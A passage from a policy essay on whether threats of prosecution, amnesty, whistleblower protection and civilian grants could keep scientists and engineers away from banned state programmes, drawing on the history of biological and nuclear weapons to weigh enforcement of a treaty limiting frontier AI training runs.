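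Some staff at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, knew that a treaty banned their work. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, recalls in the memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that a KGB officer explained the treaty to new staff and added that the Americans were surely cheating. Alibek believed this, but visited former American weapons sites in December 1991, found no sign of an active program, and soon resigned.

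These scientists did not face prosecution, so their history cannot show that it fails to deter. Their own government ran the program, and no foreign court was pursuing them. The history does show that a treaty ban alone restrained few people, and that a state can persuade people to work on a banned program by claiming that the other side is breaking the ban. AI engineers might accept that claim even more readily, since a training run is easier to hide than an anthrax factory.

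### What the Khan cases changed

Harrell (2011) reports in *Nuclear Proliferation* that nobody from the Khan network was still in prison by September 2011. A court had convicted Henk Slebos, Khan's Dutch friend, in the 1980s of exporting an oscilloscope to Pakistan without a license, but he went back to the trade. He had spent almost no time in prison for that conviction and may have concluded that the risk was acceptable.

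States kept buying goods for nuclear and missile programs after 2004. In January 2020, American prosecutors charged five men with running a network that had obtained goods for Pakistan's nuclear program from 29 American companies between 2014 and 2019. Li Fangwei, the Chinese supplier to Iran's missile program, allegedly kept supplying it through new front companies after New York prosecutors first charged him in 2009. North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant in 2010.

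No private network offering a complete enrichment plant has come to light since then. Fear of prison may have contributed, but so did the seizure at sea, new export laws and closer watch by intelligence agencies, all of which came at about the same time. Wagner attributes the Swiss suppliers' conduct mainly to greed. If that is right, better detection and the loss of profits should discourage suppliers like them more than the governments that buy from them.

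### How the threat can backfire

An indictment can tie a scientist more closely to the state. A scientist who might otherwise have moved to a foreign university or company may be left with only one safe employer, the government running the banned project, which can use that dependence to keep the scientist at work.

Prosecutions can also frighten people who have done nothing wrong. The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and technology theft for China. Prosecutors charged several academics over undisclosed Chinese ties, often without alleging that they had stolen anything. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was acquitted in September 2021 after an earlier jury could not agree. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022, and the department ended the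 initiative the next month.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2023) surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent. Of these, 42 percent said they were afraid to do research in the United States, and 61 percent had thought about leaving. Academics who were already worried may have been more likely to answer. More Chinese-born scientists left after 2018, but the pandemic and better jobs in China also contributed. Even a small effect would matter for AI, because a researcher who leaves an American laboratory out of fear could join the project that prosecutors wanted to weaken.

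The threat of prosecution may do the most harm by discouraging defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in 1989 and revealed the scale of the Soviet program. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and told its government much more. Both men would have found it harder to defect if the countries receiving them had planned to put them on trial.

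The threat of prosecution could be too weak to keep an engineer out of a state project but strong enough to stop the engineer from leaving it. In the earlier calculation, an engineer who stays in the country and works in the state laboratory faces an expected cost of $8,000. One who defects to a country that treats the work as a crime might face, say, a 50 percent chance of the full $5 million punishment, an expected cost of $2.5 million.

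### Amnesty, whistleblowing and civilian work

Amnesty can remove the fear of prosecution that can discourage people from defecting. Governments could promise in advance not to prosecute anyone who leaves a banned project and tells inspectors everything they know, except whoever ordered the project. The promise has to bind every member of the agreement, because a defector who would be safe in Canada may still fear arrest in another member country on the way there.

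After apartheid, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission could grant amnesty for political crimes in exchange for full disclosure. Wouter Basson, who had led the country's secret chemical and biological weapons program, did not apply, and a court acquitted him in 2002. People with a good chance of acquittal have little reason to confess, so an amnesty is most useful when prosecutors already have strong evidence or when the applicant wants to leave the project anyway.

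Whistleblowers need protection from their own state more than from foreign prosecutors. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear center, gave details of its weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Anyone considering a similar disclosure about an AI project would weigh the risk of such punishment against an uncertain benefit to the world. A credible offer of protection would include secure ways to report, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and enough money to start again.

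Rewards are easier to arrange for informants outside the project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. A similar reward could tempt a warehouse manager or freight agent who has seen chips being diverted. At 10 percent, an informant in the Applied Materials case would have received about $25 million of the $252.5 million penalty. An engineer working for a foreign state would usually earn nothing this way, because nobody can fine the state.

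Scientists with paid civilian work have less to gain from joining a weapons program and less to lose by refusing. The International Science and Technology Center opened in Moscow in 1994, with money from the United States, the European Union and Japan, to give former Soviet weapons scientists grants for peaceful research. The annotated draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website cites the center as a precedent and traces it to an American program for dismantling Soviet weapons.

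Some evidence suggests that the grants worked. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists with relevant skills. About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, and those with Western grants were less likely to say so. This doesn't prove that the grants caused the difference, because scientists who already preferred to work with the West may have been more likely to apply for them. Scientists who said they would consider such a job also might not have taken one.

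The money did not always go to weapons scientists. In 2007, American auditors reviewed a sample of projects in a related Energy Department program and reported that more than half the scientists paid had not claimed any weapons experience. Russia left the Moscow center in 2015.

Conditions for civilian grants were unusually favorable in the 1990s. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and its laboratories could barely pay their staff, so a small grant could compete with a salary that often went unpaid. The Russian government also initially welcomed the help. A country racing to build a prohibited AI system would pay its engineers well and would not let foreigners offer them other jobs. Civilian grants are therefore more likely to help after a state has agreed to stop, when thousands of specialists suddenly need work, than to make it stop.

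### Are there fewer than 150 people to deter?

All these measures would be easier if a frontier training run depended on a small group. The annotated draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It quotes a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab. Luan thought fewer than 150 people could be trusted with the enormous computing budget a frontier model needs.

Luan was estimating how many people have the skill to use an enormous budget well, not how many would behave responsibly. If the estimate is roughly right, governments could identify all of them. The draft would already allow inspectors to interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics and to monitor their jobs and whereabouts. Paying them to do something else would also be affordable. At $10 million each, 150 people would cost $1.5 billion a year, which is little compared with what the largest AI companies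 spend on computing.

But Luan's number is one executive's guess and is probably too low for this purpose. A company will trust only the best people with its money, while a government in a hurry might accept someone who wastes half the computing power. Skills also spread, and people who work under one of the 150 today can lead a run themselves in a few years. The team behind Covenant-72B used volunteers' machines to train a model at about half the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. As AI systems take over more of the research, a project may need fewer human experts.

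Deterrence would also have to work on nearly everyone in the group. Suppose a country has 30 people who could lead a training run and its project needs five. If half refused, 15 would remain, three times as many as the project needs. The threat would have to deter at least 26 people, or 87 percent, to leave the project short of staff, and the government could pressure the rest to stay.

Relying on a small group is a greater weakness for a state that has to recruit its experts abroad. If such a state needs five foreigners to lead a project, all of them have another country to return to and a lot to lose there. The effect of the 2022 rule on chip staff suggests that many would leave or never accept the job. The United States and China have enough experts at home to avoid this problem.
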